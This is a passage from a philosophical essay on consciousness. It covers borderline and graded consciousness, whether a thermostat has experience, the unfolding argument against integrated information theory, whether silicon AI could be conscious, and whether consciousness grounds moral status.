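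Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line because most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. Workspace theories, for example, don't specify how widely information must spread in the brain before it becomes conscious. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he adds that information might reach only some of the processes in a brain or machine. This partial spread could be a borderline case of consciousness.

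A defender of the sharp line could compare the start of experience to water freezing, but many properties of water change together when it freezes. If experience also began suddenly, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to jump at the same time. Schwitzgebel finds no evidence that they always do in sleep, anaesthesia or the development of a fetus. If experience jumps while everything else hardly changes, then it makes little difference to what anyone thinks or does, which is hard to believe.

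The defender could instead say that the first experience is tiny. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny view, because owning one penny is definitely different from owning nothing, though it buys hardly anything more. He objects that it is hard to find a creature with so little experience. A lizard sees a great deal, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably experiences more than a small grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, so the search moves to ever simpler systems, towards Chalmers's thermostat.

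This objection assumes that experience increases in step with perception, which may be false. Ginsburg and Jablonka imagine animals whose nerve nets give them a raw feeling like static on a screen. Such animals could respond to many things while experiencing almost nothing. The idea is speculative, but it describes the sort of creature that Schwitzgebel says is hard to find.

Michael Tye tried to keep consciousness all-or-nothing without drawing a sharp line anywhere in nature. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, his 2021 book argues that all basic matter has a simple form of consciousness without content, called consciousness\*. A larger system has consciousness\* only if it has representations that are ready to guide action and deliberation. Tye compares this to a play, which can lack elegance as a whole even if every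 act is elegant.

The reviewer points out that this only moves the problem. Whether a representation is ready to guide action can itself be vague, as Tye admits, so a sharp start to an animal's experience would still look arbitrary. The reviewer would rather accept that consciousness is vague, and suspects that we find this hard only because we still half-believe in some extra, non-physical ingredient. People once believed that life depended on a vital force, but now accept viruses as borderline cases of life.

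Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, also rejects the idea that consciousness switches on like a light. In his book *Metazoa*, which Thompson quotes, he writes that what goes on inside an animal "can be more or less experiential". In *Boundaries of Consideration* (2023), he contrasts his view with "partial gradualism", on which experience starts abruptly and then increases smoothly. He thinks there is no abrupt start. He concedes that it is hard to say whether a simple animal has a faint form of experience or something that only resembles it, and hopes that better vocabulary will replace the question.

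An animal can be hard to classify only because we know little about it, so we should be careful about which animals we call borderline. Insects used to be a standard doubtful case. A 2022 experiment found that bumblebees avoided painfully hot feeders less when those feeders held sweeter sugar water than the cool ones, which suggests that they weigh heat against food instead of reacting by reflex. Bees had therefore seemed borderline mainly because we lacked evidence about them. Godfrey-Smith now places the borderline cases lower, around snails and slugs. After an electric shock, these animals stay more sensitive to other things for a while, which he compares to an anxious mood.

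### Gradual evolution and gradual waking

Animals differ only slightly from their parents. If experience has a sharp beginning, some animal had experiences although neither of its parents ever did. This is strange but not contradictory, since a small change can have a large effect. A sharp beginning is easier to accept if the first experience was very faint.

If consciousness has borderline cases, there need not have been a first conscious animal. There could have been thousands of generations of animals that neither definitely felt something nor definitely felt nothing. This fits better with how evolution usually works, but it raises the question of which animal was the first borderline case. Philosophers who accept vagueness usually reply that the borderline cases have no sharp boundary either. That is a reasonable answer, though it means the theory can't specify exactly where consciousness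 or the borderline range begins.

People can describe waking up afterwards, which seems to make it easier to study, but it isn't generally the start of experience, because people also have experiences in dreams. People who remember being groggy are recalling a definite experience, however confused. A borderline state would leave nothing clear to remember, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence against borderline states.

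Brain measures don't settle the matter either. Lightly sedated people had perturbational complexity scores between those of waking and anaesthetised people. Dim but definite experience could explain these scores, and so could borderline experience or experience that switched on and off. Each score comes from an average over many pulses, so someone who was conscious for only some of them might also get an intermediate score.

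Schwitzgebel also suggests looking at brief images. When a screen shows an image and then covers it with another pattern, most people see the image if it lasts 200 milliseconds, and most don't if it lasts only 30. At durations in between, people are often unsure whether they saw anything. Their experiences of some of these images may be borderline conscious. But people could also be unsure because they saw the image faintly and forgot it at once.

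Evolution and waking, then, fit Schwitzgebel's view slightly better than the opposing view, but they refute neither. His argument is persuasive if consciousness is an ordinary biological or functional process, because such processes nearly always have borderline cases. Someone who doubts that consciousness is an ordinary process has much less reason to accept his conclusion.

### Smooth measures and sudden changes

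If a dynamical quantity rose smoothly from jellyfish to mice to humans, that wouldn't prove that experience does too, because experience could begin suddenly at one particular value. Similarly, if we cool water from 20 °C, its temperature falls smoothly, but at 0 °C and normal pressure it begins to freeze. Someone who had only thermometer readings down to 1 °C couldn't tell from them that this was about to happen.

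Whether the change looks sudden also depends on the measure. Cooling a kilogram of water from 20 °C to 0 °C removes about 84 kilojoules of heat. Freezing it removes another 334 kilojoules, while the temperature stays at 0 °C. The amount of ice therefore jumps from nothing to a kilogram when plotted against temperature, but grows steadily when plotted against heat removed, with half a kilogram of ice at the halfway point. Schwitzgebel points out that even this standard example of a sharp change has intermediate stages.

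A threshold can also be sharp without a jump. Take a very large number of points and join pairs of them at random. As long as each point has fewer than one link on average, even the largest connected group contains a negligible share of the points. Above one link, a single group begins to take over:

| Average links per point | Share of points in the largest group |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% |
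| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

If experience behaved like this group, it would have a definite starting point and then grow from almost nothing, as the Luminous Penny view requires. But the threshold is perfectly sharp only for an infinite number of points, so in a real network, such as a brain, it would be slightly blurred.

To find out whether experience starts at a threshold, a researcher would need separate evidence of experience, such as reports, which people can give but snails can't.

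### Levels and dimensions

Whether clearly conscious creatures can be more or less conscious is a separate question from whether consciousness has borderline cases. Schwitzgebel notes that a car is no more a vehicle than a bicycle is, although a piece of cardboard used as a sledge is a borderline vehicle. So there could be borderline consciousness even if no clearly conscious creature were more conscious than another. Consciousness could also come in degrees without having borderline cases, as Simon's example of dim and bright lights shows.

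Doctors often talk about levels of consciousness, with coma at the bottom and ordinary wakefulness at the top. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen criticised this idea in their 2016 article *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* They argued that states such as sedation, dreaming and the minimally conscious state differ in several ways. For example, they differ in what can enter consciousness, since a patient might experience colours or sounds without recognising objects, and in whether a person can remember an experience, reason about it or act on it. A vivid dream can be rich in content even though the dreamer has little ability to reason. They also denied that being conscious of more things makes someone more conscious, since a sighted person isn't more conscious than a blind one.

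Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, apply similar thinking to species. They propose five dimensions:

| Dimension | What varies |
|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How much detail an animal experiences through its senses |
| Evaluative richness | How varied and finely graded its good and bad feelings are |
| Integration at a time | How far its experiences at one moment form a single whole |
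| Integration across time | How far its experience connects past, present and future |
| Self-consciousness | How far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world |

On this approach, a species has a profile instead of a rank. Even perceptual richness can't be reduced to one number, because it can differ between the senses. A mouse might have a richer experience of smell than a human but a poorer experience of sight.

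An animal may also have one dimension of consciousness and entirely lack another. Godfrey-Smith once wondered whether some insects might have perceptual experience without feeling pain. He takes this less seriously because of the work on bumblebees, but he still thinks it is possible in principle.

To see what this does to a ranking, take two invented animals and score them out of ten on three of the dimensions:

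| | Animal A | Animal B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | 8 | 4 |
| Evaluative richness | 3 | 6 |
| Integration across time | 4 | 5 |

A has a more detailed experience of its surroundings. B has more varied feelings and a slightly stronger sense of time. Nothing in the scores makes one of them more conscious overall. To force an order, someone has to decide how much each dimension counts. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, in the order of the table, the difference between the two totals is

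$$A - B = 4w_1 - 3w_2 - w_3$$

A therefore ranks higher only if four times the weight on perception exceeds the weight on time plus three times the weight on evaluation.

| Weights (perception, evaluation, time) | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 5.00 | 5.00 | Neither |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 5.75 | 4.75 | A |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 4.50 | 5.25 | B |

Equal weighting is as much a choice as any other weighting, and it assumes that one point means the same amount on every dimension. If the perceptual scores showed only the order of the animals, we could relabel the 8 as a 9, and the tie would become a win for A.

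Some comparisons don't depend on how the dimensions are weighted. An animal that scored 2, 2 and 3 would rank below both A and B whatever the weights, as long as none was negative and at least one was positive. So we can still rank some animals without choosing weights, but we can rank all of them only if they fall in the same order on every dimension. Mice and humans may not, if mice really do have the richer experience of smell.

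The philosopher Andrew Lee argues with Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, that it makes sense to ask whether one creature is more conscious than another, against those who think the question misuses the word. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), Lee argues that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and that most theories imply that it does. He also thinks that a creature with even the smallest amount of consciousness would count as conscious.

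Lee's position is compatible with much of what Birch and colleagues say. "More conscious" could be meaningful in the way "healthier" is. An athlete is healthier than someone with pneumonia, but there may be no answer as to whether a person with asthma is healthier than one with a bad back. Similarly, many pairs of animals might have no ranking by consciousness. A theory that identified consciousness with one measurable quantity would rank every pair, but its proponents would first have to explain why that quantity matters more than the other ways in which experiences differ.

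### Does everything alive feel?

Another way to draw the line is to say that all and only living things feel. Thompson examines whether all living things feel. He sets aside whether only living things do, because judging that would also require deciding whether robots and other artificial systems could feel.

The argument for the first half begins with what living things do to stay alive. A bacterium continually makes its own parts and dies if conditions go outside certain limits, so some conditions are good for it and others bad. Bacteria also respond to the difference. Many swim straight ahead while food is getting more concentrated, and tumble at random if the concentration falls until they find a better direction. The next step is to claim that responding to good and bad in this way requires feeling attracted and repelled, which would mean that bacteria have feelings.

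Thompson thinks the argument can't get past that step. A bacterium could respond to what is good or bad for it without anything feeling good or bad, and biologists can explain its swimming without mentioning feelings. Immune systems and insect colonies may also maintain themselves in the relevant way, but we don't usually think of either as an individual that feels.

Anaesthetics stop some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, from responding. Supporters of cellular sentience cite this as evidence, but it is weak evidence because anaesthetics affect cells in many ways that don't involve feeling.

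Thompson also finds the case for limiting sentience to animals inconclusive. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose an open-ended form of learning as a sign of consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of sights and smells, connect events separated in time, and revise what it has learned. But even if the sign is reliable, its absence doesn't show that an organism feels nothing. Godfrey-Smith considers bacteria and concludes that "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture". Thompson replies that he has no trouble seeing it there, and recalls that the biologist Lynn Margulis changed his perception of life by showing him films of microbes.

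He traces this disagreement to a circular problem. We need a tested theory of feeling to work out how widespread it is, but to test a theory we have to assume something about how widespread feeling is. This difficulty is real, but it doesn't make both conclusions equally likely. A mouse resembles us in its brain, its learning and its response to injury, while a bacterium shares little with us beyond being alive. If similarity to the one case we are sure of is any evidence of feeling, we should be much more confident that a mouse feels than that a bacterium does.

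Thompson leaves aside the half of the claim that matters for the thermostat, but his account of life suggests a reason to exclude thermostats. A thermostat doesn't make or repair its own parts, and a cold room is bad for the people in it but not for the thermostat.

### Where the thermostat goes

There is a difference between scoring zero and not being on a scale at all. A shop that sells nothing all day has sales of zero, but a tree has no sales figure. The views in this dispute put the thermostat in different places:

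| View | Place of the thermostat |
|---|---|
| Experience has a sharp beginning | Zero, if the threshold lies above it; Simon doesn't say where it lies |
| There are borderline cases | Zero, if it falls well below the grey area, as it would on most theories of the brain |
| Experience goes along with information, as Chalmers tentatively suggests | Nearly zero, with three simple experiences |
| Basic matter has consciousness\* | Zero as a whole, presumably, although its particles have some |
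| Experience grows with agency and nervous systems, as Godfrey-Smith thinks | Zero or nearly zero, since it has very little of the first and none of the second |
| Only living things feel | Not on the scale |
| Consciousness has several dimensions | Zero on some dimensions and not on the scale for others |

The last row needs explanation. If a thermostat has no experience, we can reasonably give it zero for perceptual richness. But integration at a time measures how well a creature's experiences fit together, and the thermostat would have none to fit together. A zero for integration would give it the same score as an animal whose experiences were completely fragmented, even though that animal might be in pain.

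## Could two systems share their dynamics and differ in experience?

Placing the thermostat anywhere on the scale assumes some link between the physical facts about a system and whether it feels anything. *The View From Inside* (Lewis, 2026) describes the hard problem of consciousness as how and why we have subjective experiences at all. Chalmers, who named the problem, also developed it into an objection to every dynamical measure, however good.

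### The objection from structure and dynamics

To calculate a dynamical measure, a researcher needs to know what parts a system has, how they affect one another and how their states change. These facts imply others of the same sort, as the four rules of the heating loop imply its 27-minute cycle. Chalmers argues that facts about structure and change imply only more facts about structure and change. The fact that a burn hurts seems to be of a different sort, so even a complete list of facts about structure and change would not imply it.

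Chalmers also uses zombies like those in Simon's argument. A person's zombie twin would match them atom for atom, so its brain would respond the same way to a magnetic pulse, and it would have the same integrated information and be the same kind of particle. If such a twin is possible, none of these measures guarantees experience, and no improved measure would either.

Critics mostly attack the step from "conceivable" to "possible". People could once conceive of water that wasn't H₂O, although no such water could exist. Chalmers replies that they were conceiving of some other liquid that looked and tasted like water. That explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. This is a good reply, but he assumes that feeling pain tells us enough about it to rule out a hidden physical nature, and his opponents doubt that.

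Even if zombies are impossible, a ranking of felt experience needs an extra premise that links the measured quantity to experience. Chalmers defends a premise of this sort in *The Conscious Mind*. He argues that, as a matter of natural law, a system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious one has the same experiences. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. The person still says that a tomato looks bright red. If the red were fading to pale pink, a rational and attentive person would be wrong about their own experience and would never notice. Chalmers finds this implausible.

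His answer is that two systems could conceivably share their dynamics and differ in experience, but that in our world, systems whose dynamics match in enough detail have the same experience. A single complexity score is not nearly detailed enough, because two systems can have the same score and almost nothing else in common.

*Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal* bases its answer on integrated information theory (IIT). On this view, a system with integrated information has a special kind of structure, made up of the causes and effects that its parts have within the system, and the meaning of that structure is intrinsic to it. But the integrated information of the two-unit loop came entirely from its update rule, which is ordinary structure and dynamics. Getting from this structure to a feeling still requires the theory's claim that this structure and the feeling are identical.

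### Identity, function and illusion

In the interview with Friston and Sobrado, Friston also says that the brain is identical to experience rather than the cause of it. He says the only real causation is the lawful way a system's present state determines how it changes, as in the equation with a flow and random fluctuations. On his view, it is therefore a mistake to say that belief updating causes experience, because "belief updating" and "experience" describe a single process.

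He adds that the same process has two mathematical descriptions. Suppose a group of neurons encodes the probability that a room is cold, with one spike per second for each percentage point. When a sensor reads "cold", their firing rate rises from 20 to 50 spikes per second. A physiologist can calculate how much energy the extra spikes use, and a statistician can describe the same rise as a change of belief from 20% to 50%, or 0.32 bits. Neither description includes a cause that the other leaves out.

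Neither description mentions experience, so identifying experience with either one is a further claim. It is also unclear which one experience is supposed to be identical to. If experience is identical to the brain's physical activity, a machine with the same beliefs but different physics might feel nothing. If it is identical to belief updating, anything that updates its beliefs in the same way has the same experience, whatever it is made of. Friston doesn't choose between these views in his reply, and they give different answers to whether two systems could share their abstract dynamics but differ in experience.

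Functionalists hold that to be in pain is to be in a state with a certain function, which includes responding to injury, making an animal guard the wound and teaching it to avoid the cause. On this view, a zombie would be in pain because it would have such a state, and anyone who claims to imagine a zombie without pain has misdescribed what they are imagining. Friston agrees that his account of experience is functionalist, although he says the free energy principle itself is neutral.

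Sobrado raises the standard objection that evolution could have selected mechanisms that do the same job without any experience. He answers that evolution depends on random variation, so it could by chance have arrived at the mechanism with experience. This answer concedes too much, because a functionalist should deny that anything could do the whole job without experience.

Functionalism gives little support to most of the measures, because they don't identify the functional roles of a system's states. For example, a brain and a stirred cup of coffee could be equally irreversible.

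Illusionists reject the assumption that there is something extra to explain. *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) presents illusionism as a general framework for specific theories of consciousness. In Sobrado's summary of Graziano's own view, consciousness is a model that the brain produces to understand itself. In this model, the brain has mysterious inner feelings, and science has to explain why we believe the model. That question is about structure and dynamics, so the objection does not apply.

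Many people find illusionism impossible to believe, since an illusion of agony seems to hurt as much as agony does. Illusionism would also change what a scale of sentience should measure, because an illusionist would look for a particular kind of self-model. A thermostat lacks one, and a mouse might too, even though it avoids injury and learns from it.

### A loop and its unfolded copy

Chalmers imagines systems with the same physical structure but different experiences. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) instead start from systems that behave the same but differ in structure, and ask how anyone could find out that their experiences differ.

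The two-unit loop used earlier to explain integrated information is enough to show the idea. A and B copy each other at every step, and a lamp lights whenever A is on. Now build a chain in which B copies A and C copies B. Nothing in the chain affects A, which goes off again after an experimenter has switched it on. The chain's lamp lights whenever A or C is on. In both devices, everything is off until the experimenter switches A on at step 0:

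| Step | Loop: A, B | Loop's lamp | Chain: A, B, C | Chain's lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on, off | on | on, off, off | on |
| 1 | off, on | off | off, on, off | off |
| 2 | on, off | on | off, off, on | on |
| 3 | off, on | off | off, off, off | off |
| 4 | on, off | on | off, off, off | off |

The loop has a system integrated information of 2 ibits and the chain has none. But someone who could only switch A on and watch the lamp for steps 0 to 3 couldn't tell which device they had. The lamps differ at step 4, but the builder could extend the match to step 5 by adding two units, D and E, and also wiring the lamp to E. With more units, the builder can make the match last as long as they like.

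The same unfolding works for much more complicated networks, but it takes many more neurons. The simplest way is to copy the whole network for every step. Unfolding a brain of 86 billion neurons for an hour, with one step per millisecond, would take 3.6 million copies, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ neurons. Nobody will build such a network, but the argument requires only that it could exist.

Doerig and colleagues apply the argument to all "causal structure theories", which hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact. It has four premises:

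1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in the case of consciousness these depend on people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such networks unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Internal workings can't serve as an independent sign of consciousness, because their connection with consciousness is what we are trying to discover.

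If the network without feedback is conscious, theories that require feedback for consciousness are false. Supporters of these theories can insist that it isn't conscious, but no experiment could show this, and the only reason to believe it is that the theories imply it.

In their best thought experiment, surgeons replace only the sound-processing areas of someone's brain with an implant that has no feedback but sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient still says they enjoy the sound of rain and passes every hearing test as before. A causal structure theory may imply that the patient no longer hears anything consciously, but nothing the patient says or does could confirm it.

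Conversely, an engineer can give a network without feedback as much integrated information as they like while keeping its outputs the same. They add a highly integrated device, then a second stage that exactly undoes the device's effect on the signal. Doerig and colleagues add that if IIT were right about which structures produce which experiences, a network could report seeing a cat while experiencing the smell of ham.

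They don't think this makes measures of integration useless for assessing patients. Feedback lets a brain do a lot with few neurons, which matters because the brain has to fit inside a skull. Integration may therefore accompany consciousness in humans without being the same thing. That would explain why the perturbational complexity index works on people, but it gives no reason to expect the index to work on systems without that size limit.

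### What counts as evidence?

Supporters of IIT had accepted the second premise years earlier. *Consciousness* (2014) describes a network without feedback that behaves just like a human, and concludes that it would be a "perfect" zombie. They don't see this consequence of the theory as a problem.

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, replies that we trust reports only because each of us knows from our own case that they go with experience. We can reasonably extend that trust to other healthy adults because they are built like us. An unfolded copy makes the same sounds, but nobody knows from their own case that the copy's sounds go with experience. On this view, the copy's reports are not evidence against the theory.

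Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that this undermines IIT's foundations. If experience can vary while every report stays the same, then experience makes no difference to reports, and we can't trust what people say about it. But IIT's starting points, such as the claim that every experience is a unified whole, come from people's reports of their own experience.

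A supporter can reply that in an ordinary brain, the structure that constitutes the experience also produces the report, so the report matches the experience. That seems right for people as they are, but it doesn't resolve the case of the hearing implant, where the theory implies that a sincere patient is wrong about whether they can hear.

Other critics object to the restriction on evidence, because researchers can also look inside a system. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much internal recording it takes to tell two systems apart. They compared a network of four noisy units with feedback, which had integrated information of 0.28 bits, with a chain without feedback, which had zero. Both produced the same outputs, with the same probabilities, two steps after any input, so no number of trials that recorded only those inputs and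 outputs could distinguish them. Recording one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units did so after about four. In the lamp example, observing B once, at step 3, would be enough to tell the systems apart.

Recording only part of a system can be nearly as uninformative as recording none of it. When He and colleagues left one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded, the same one-step data could fit any value from 0 to 1.13 bits, almost the whole range possible for a network of that size. Brain recordings leave out far more than a quarter of the neurons.

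Looking inside therefore shows which network has feedback but not which one feels. The fourth premise is about which one feels, and it is too strong as it stands. Scientists often apply a theory tested in accessible cases to inaccessible ones. Astronomers, for example, infer the temperature of the sun's core without measuring it directly. If IIT predicted people's experiences much better than its rivals did, that would be some reason to believe what it implies about unfolded copies.

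*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) explains that researchers test a theory of consciousness by looking for mismatches between its predictions and people's reports. Structure and function usually change together in brains, and where they do, a theory based on structure and a rival based on function would make the same predictions about reports. To favour structure over function, researchers would need a case where a change in structure alone altered someone's report. But a report is an output, so if it changes, the function has changed too.

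Two further objections concern what unfolding preserves. *Time consciousness* argues that the unfolding argument treats time as discrete moments, with an input at one and an output at another, whereas experience may depend on continuous processes. *When philosophical nuance matters* notes that IIT also ties experience to an abstract organisation that different materials could share, which makes it look rather like a more fine-grained functionalism. Both sides could then agree that organisation matters and disagree only about how much of it has to stay the same.

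### Same states, different parts

According to integrated information theory (IIT), two systems could share their dynamics and differ in experience. Albantakis writes that two systems can have the same transitions between their overall states and still differ in integrated information, because their parts interact differently.

The loop provides a small example of this as well. Compare it with another pair, X and Y, in which X never changes, and Y changes at every step if X is on and stays as it is if X is off:

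| Overall state | Loop: A, B | One-way pair: X, Y | Next overall state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off, off | off, off | 1 |
| 2 | on, on | off, on | 2 |
| 3 | on, off | on, off | 4 |
| 4 | off, on | on, on | 3 |

In both systems, overall states 1 and 2 persist while 3 and 4 alternate, so someone who recorded only the state numbers would find no difference. But in the one-way pair Y has no effect on X, so the pair as a whole has no integrated information, while the loop has 2 ibits.

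*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) proposes that a measure of consciousness must give the same result for any two systems whose state-transition diagrams match in this way. Integrated information fails this test, and so do the kinds in the free energy typology, which depend on wiring. Complexity scores calculated from separate electrodes also fail, because A flickers between states 3 and 4 while X stays on. Time irreversibility passes if it is calculated from overall states.

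The requirement is attractive if experience belongs to the way a whole system's state changes over time. Supporters of IIT can reasonably answer that A, B, X and Y are real parts, and that numbering the overall states discards the facts about which part affects which. We can't determine from the mathematics which facts matter to experience.

Very similar systems can also get very different scores. In one network that He and colleagues studied, an arbitrarily small drop in the reliability of one unit reduced the network's integrated information from 1.13 to 0.33 bits. This happened because a tiny change can make the rule for finding a system's weakest point select a different cut. The fuller structure of causes and effects, which IIT identifies with the quality of experience, changed by only 0.02%. A supporter of IIT could therefore say that the experience hardly changed, but a ranking based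 on integrated information alone would place the network much lower after a tiny physical change.

### Simulation and material

A laptop can run the four rules of the heating loop and produce the same table of temperatures without warming anything. People disagree about whether there would be any experience if the laptop ran a perfect simulation of a mouse's brain. Searle liked to point out that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. A simulated calculator does calculate, however, so the dispute is partly about whether experience is more like a storm or more like calculation.

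In *Artificial Consciousness* (2024), the philosopher Wanja Wiese uses the free energy principle to address this question. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and asks whether a computer that simulates them would be conscious. He argues that it also matters how the parts of the hardware affect one another. In a real heating system, the heater warms the room directly. In an ordinary computer, a processor fetches the heater's value from memory, calculates a new value for the room, and writes it back. Every influence between the simulated parts passes through the same processor, so the boundaries and connections in the simulation don't correspond to those in the machine. Wiese thinks this could distinguish a system that replicates consciousness from one that only simulates it.

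IIT leads to a similar result. Albantakis describes a small model of a standard computer that simulates an integrated system. The computer's causal structure is fundamentally different from that of the system it simulates. Neither argument rules out experience in silicon. A chip whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do might have experience under both.

Godfrey-Smith thinks matching connections are not enough. In *Metazoa*, he stresses the large-scale electrical rhythms of brains as well as the signals that pass from one neuron to another. A program can calculate such rhythms without any comparable rhythm occurring in the computer. On his view, dynamics still matter as much to experience, but they must be physically present, and a simulation only has numbers that stand for them. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* lists him, along with Anil Seth and Ned Block, among those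 who think conscious AI is a distant prospect, if it is possible at all.

Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* in 2026 that intelligence and consciousness are different, that running the right algorithm may not be enough for consciousness, and that what a system is made of may matter. They concluded that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious". They agree more on that conclusion than on the reasons for it. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, ties consciousness to being a living organism, and thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Tononi's theory requires integration, which a nonliving device could have. A thermostat with the right feedback might therefore have a place on Tononi's scale but not on Seth's.

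Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, agrees that current AI systems probably aren't conscious but objects that the article gives little evidence for any special property of living material. The article mentions electrochemical synapses, electromagnetic fields, metabolism and the way organisms produce themselves, but doesn't show why any of these should matter. Mitchell suggests a middle position in which a brain's functions, such as weighing evidence or carrying a pain signal, might be what matters, even if brains don't perform them by running step-by-step logic as digital computers do.

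*Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026) criticises the distinction between intelligence and consciousness. Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly, as "doing, or performing functions", that anything a scientist could measure in a machine counts as intelligence. On their definition, a machine's self-monitoring would count only as evidence of intelligence, however closely it resembled ours. Fleming objects that this rules out conscious AI by argument instead of by experiment. He also finds it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness depends on biological details while planning and imagination don't.

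His criticism is fair when applied to behaviour. But researchers can use functions such as self-monitoring to study human consciousness because they can compare those functions with people's reports of their experiences. A machine trained on human writing can produce similar reports whether or not it has experiences. To learn from its functions whether it does, we would first have to know that those functions accompany experience in machines as they do in people.

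### Beyond the people who can report

Every measure of consciousness is hard to calibrate, that is, to check against something already trusted. Researchers can calibrate the perturbational complexity index on people who say, after waking, whether they were having experiences. Even this check is imperfect, because someone who had an experience under anaesthesia and forgot it would count as unconscious.

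Success with people is compatible with very different rules for everything else. The table compares three:

| Proposed rule: a system is conscious if its response to a pulse is complex and... | Awake human | Deeply anaesthetised human | Awake mouse | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing more is needed | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the length of the recording |
| it has a brain | Yes | No | Yes | No |
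| it has a brain capable of language | Yes | No | No | No |

These rules agree about every talking adult, so no experiment on such adults can separate them, but other considerations can. The third rule would also deny experience to newborn babies, and it puts a sharp break in evolution between very similar brains. Using the measure on mice is still an extrapolation, but mice resemble us in other ways, which makes the extrapolation short and gives it independent support.

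Extrapolating further requires a second measure that agrees with the first where both work. For example, mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer is useless below that temperature, but scientists can use a gas thermometer there because the two agree at higher temperatures. Behaviour might play a similar role for mice. If people could do some task only when they were conscious of what they saw, a mouse's success at the same task would be a second sign to compare with its brain activity. A thermostat has no brain activity and no behaviour of that kind, so there is no second measure to check its score against.

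Albantakis takes this as a reason to develop theories. She accepts that researchers can extend findings from humans to animals based on common ancestry and similar abilities. For systems built very differently from us, she thinks only a general theory can help, even though it must be tested on healthy adults who can report their experiences.

Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen draw almost the opposite lesson in "Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?" (*Neuron*, October 2026). Their answer is no, according to Highfield (2026) in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* Goodale and Owen complain that supporters of these theories can explain away almost any result by calling a failed prediction an "implementation problem" or by changing what a term means. They cite the Cogitate experiment, which left IIT and workspace theory largely intact despite their failed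 predictions. Highfield shares their view and is a friend and occasional co-author of Owen's.

The complaint applies to Cogitate, but some of the fault may lie elsewhere. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the experiment's more important lesson is about the measurements. *Illuminating consciousness* adds that the theories are meant to explain different things. Workspace theory is mainly about how information becomes available for report, while IIT is about why there is experience at all, so one result needn't count equally for or against both.

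Goodale and Owen would rather see careful experiments, and they give a strong example whose results no grand theory had predicted. Twenty years ago, Owen's team asked a patient in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home. Her brain responded as healthy volunteers' brains did, and some later patients used such mental tasks to answer yes-or-no questions.

The method worked because the volunteers could say what they were imagining and the patient could understand the request. It allowed reports from people who had seemed unable to give them. A mouse can't understand a request to imagine playing tennis, and even from careful experiments on a thermostat we would only learn more about how its switch works.

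## Would a higher place on the scale mean greater moral status?

Even a well-calibrated measure of experience wouldn't show which systems have the stronger claim on us. The argument from a dynamical rank to moral status has four steps, and each could fail even if the others hold:

| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| From a dynamical signature to felt experience | Two systems have the same score, but only one of them feels anything |
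| From felt experience to valence | A system has experiences, but none is pleasant or unpleasant |
| From valence to a moral claim | What matters morally is something other than pleasure and pain |
| From more of the quantity to a stronger claim | The quantity grows, but the system doesn't have any more to gain or lose |

Unfolded networks and simulations give reason to doubt the first step. The other three steps depend at least as much on moral philosophy as on neuroscience.

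### Conscious without pleasure or pain

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers separates experience from valence by imagining beings he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*. His Vulcans consciously see, think and act, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. They can still have projects, such as advancing science, because they judge these to be important. As far as he knows, no human is like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman he mentions, feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

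Chalmers thinks killing a Vulcan to save an hour's drive would be monstrous, and about as bad as killing a human for the same reason. If he is right, a being can have full moral status without valence.

He supports this intuition with an argument about humans whose pleasures and pains are all tiny. If they matter as much as anyone else, it seems odd that removing the last trace of feeling would make them stop mattering. If they matter less, then so do real people with a narrow emotional range, which he finds obviously false. The first half of the argument is weaker, because losing the last of something can matter more than losing any of the rest. Destroying the last copy of a book loses the book, even if destroying any earlier copy hardly mattered. The second half is a problem for any ranking of moral status by strength of feeling, since such a ranking would apply to people as well as species.

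In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies argues that only beings capable of pleasure or displeasure have moral status. He thinks people who appeal to the Vulcan case confuse mattering for one's own sake with mattering because of others. He says that destroying a rainforest for convenience would also be monstrous, although nothing is good or bad for the rainforest in the way that pain is bad for a mouse. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad if it affected nobody else.

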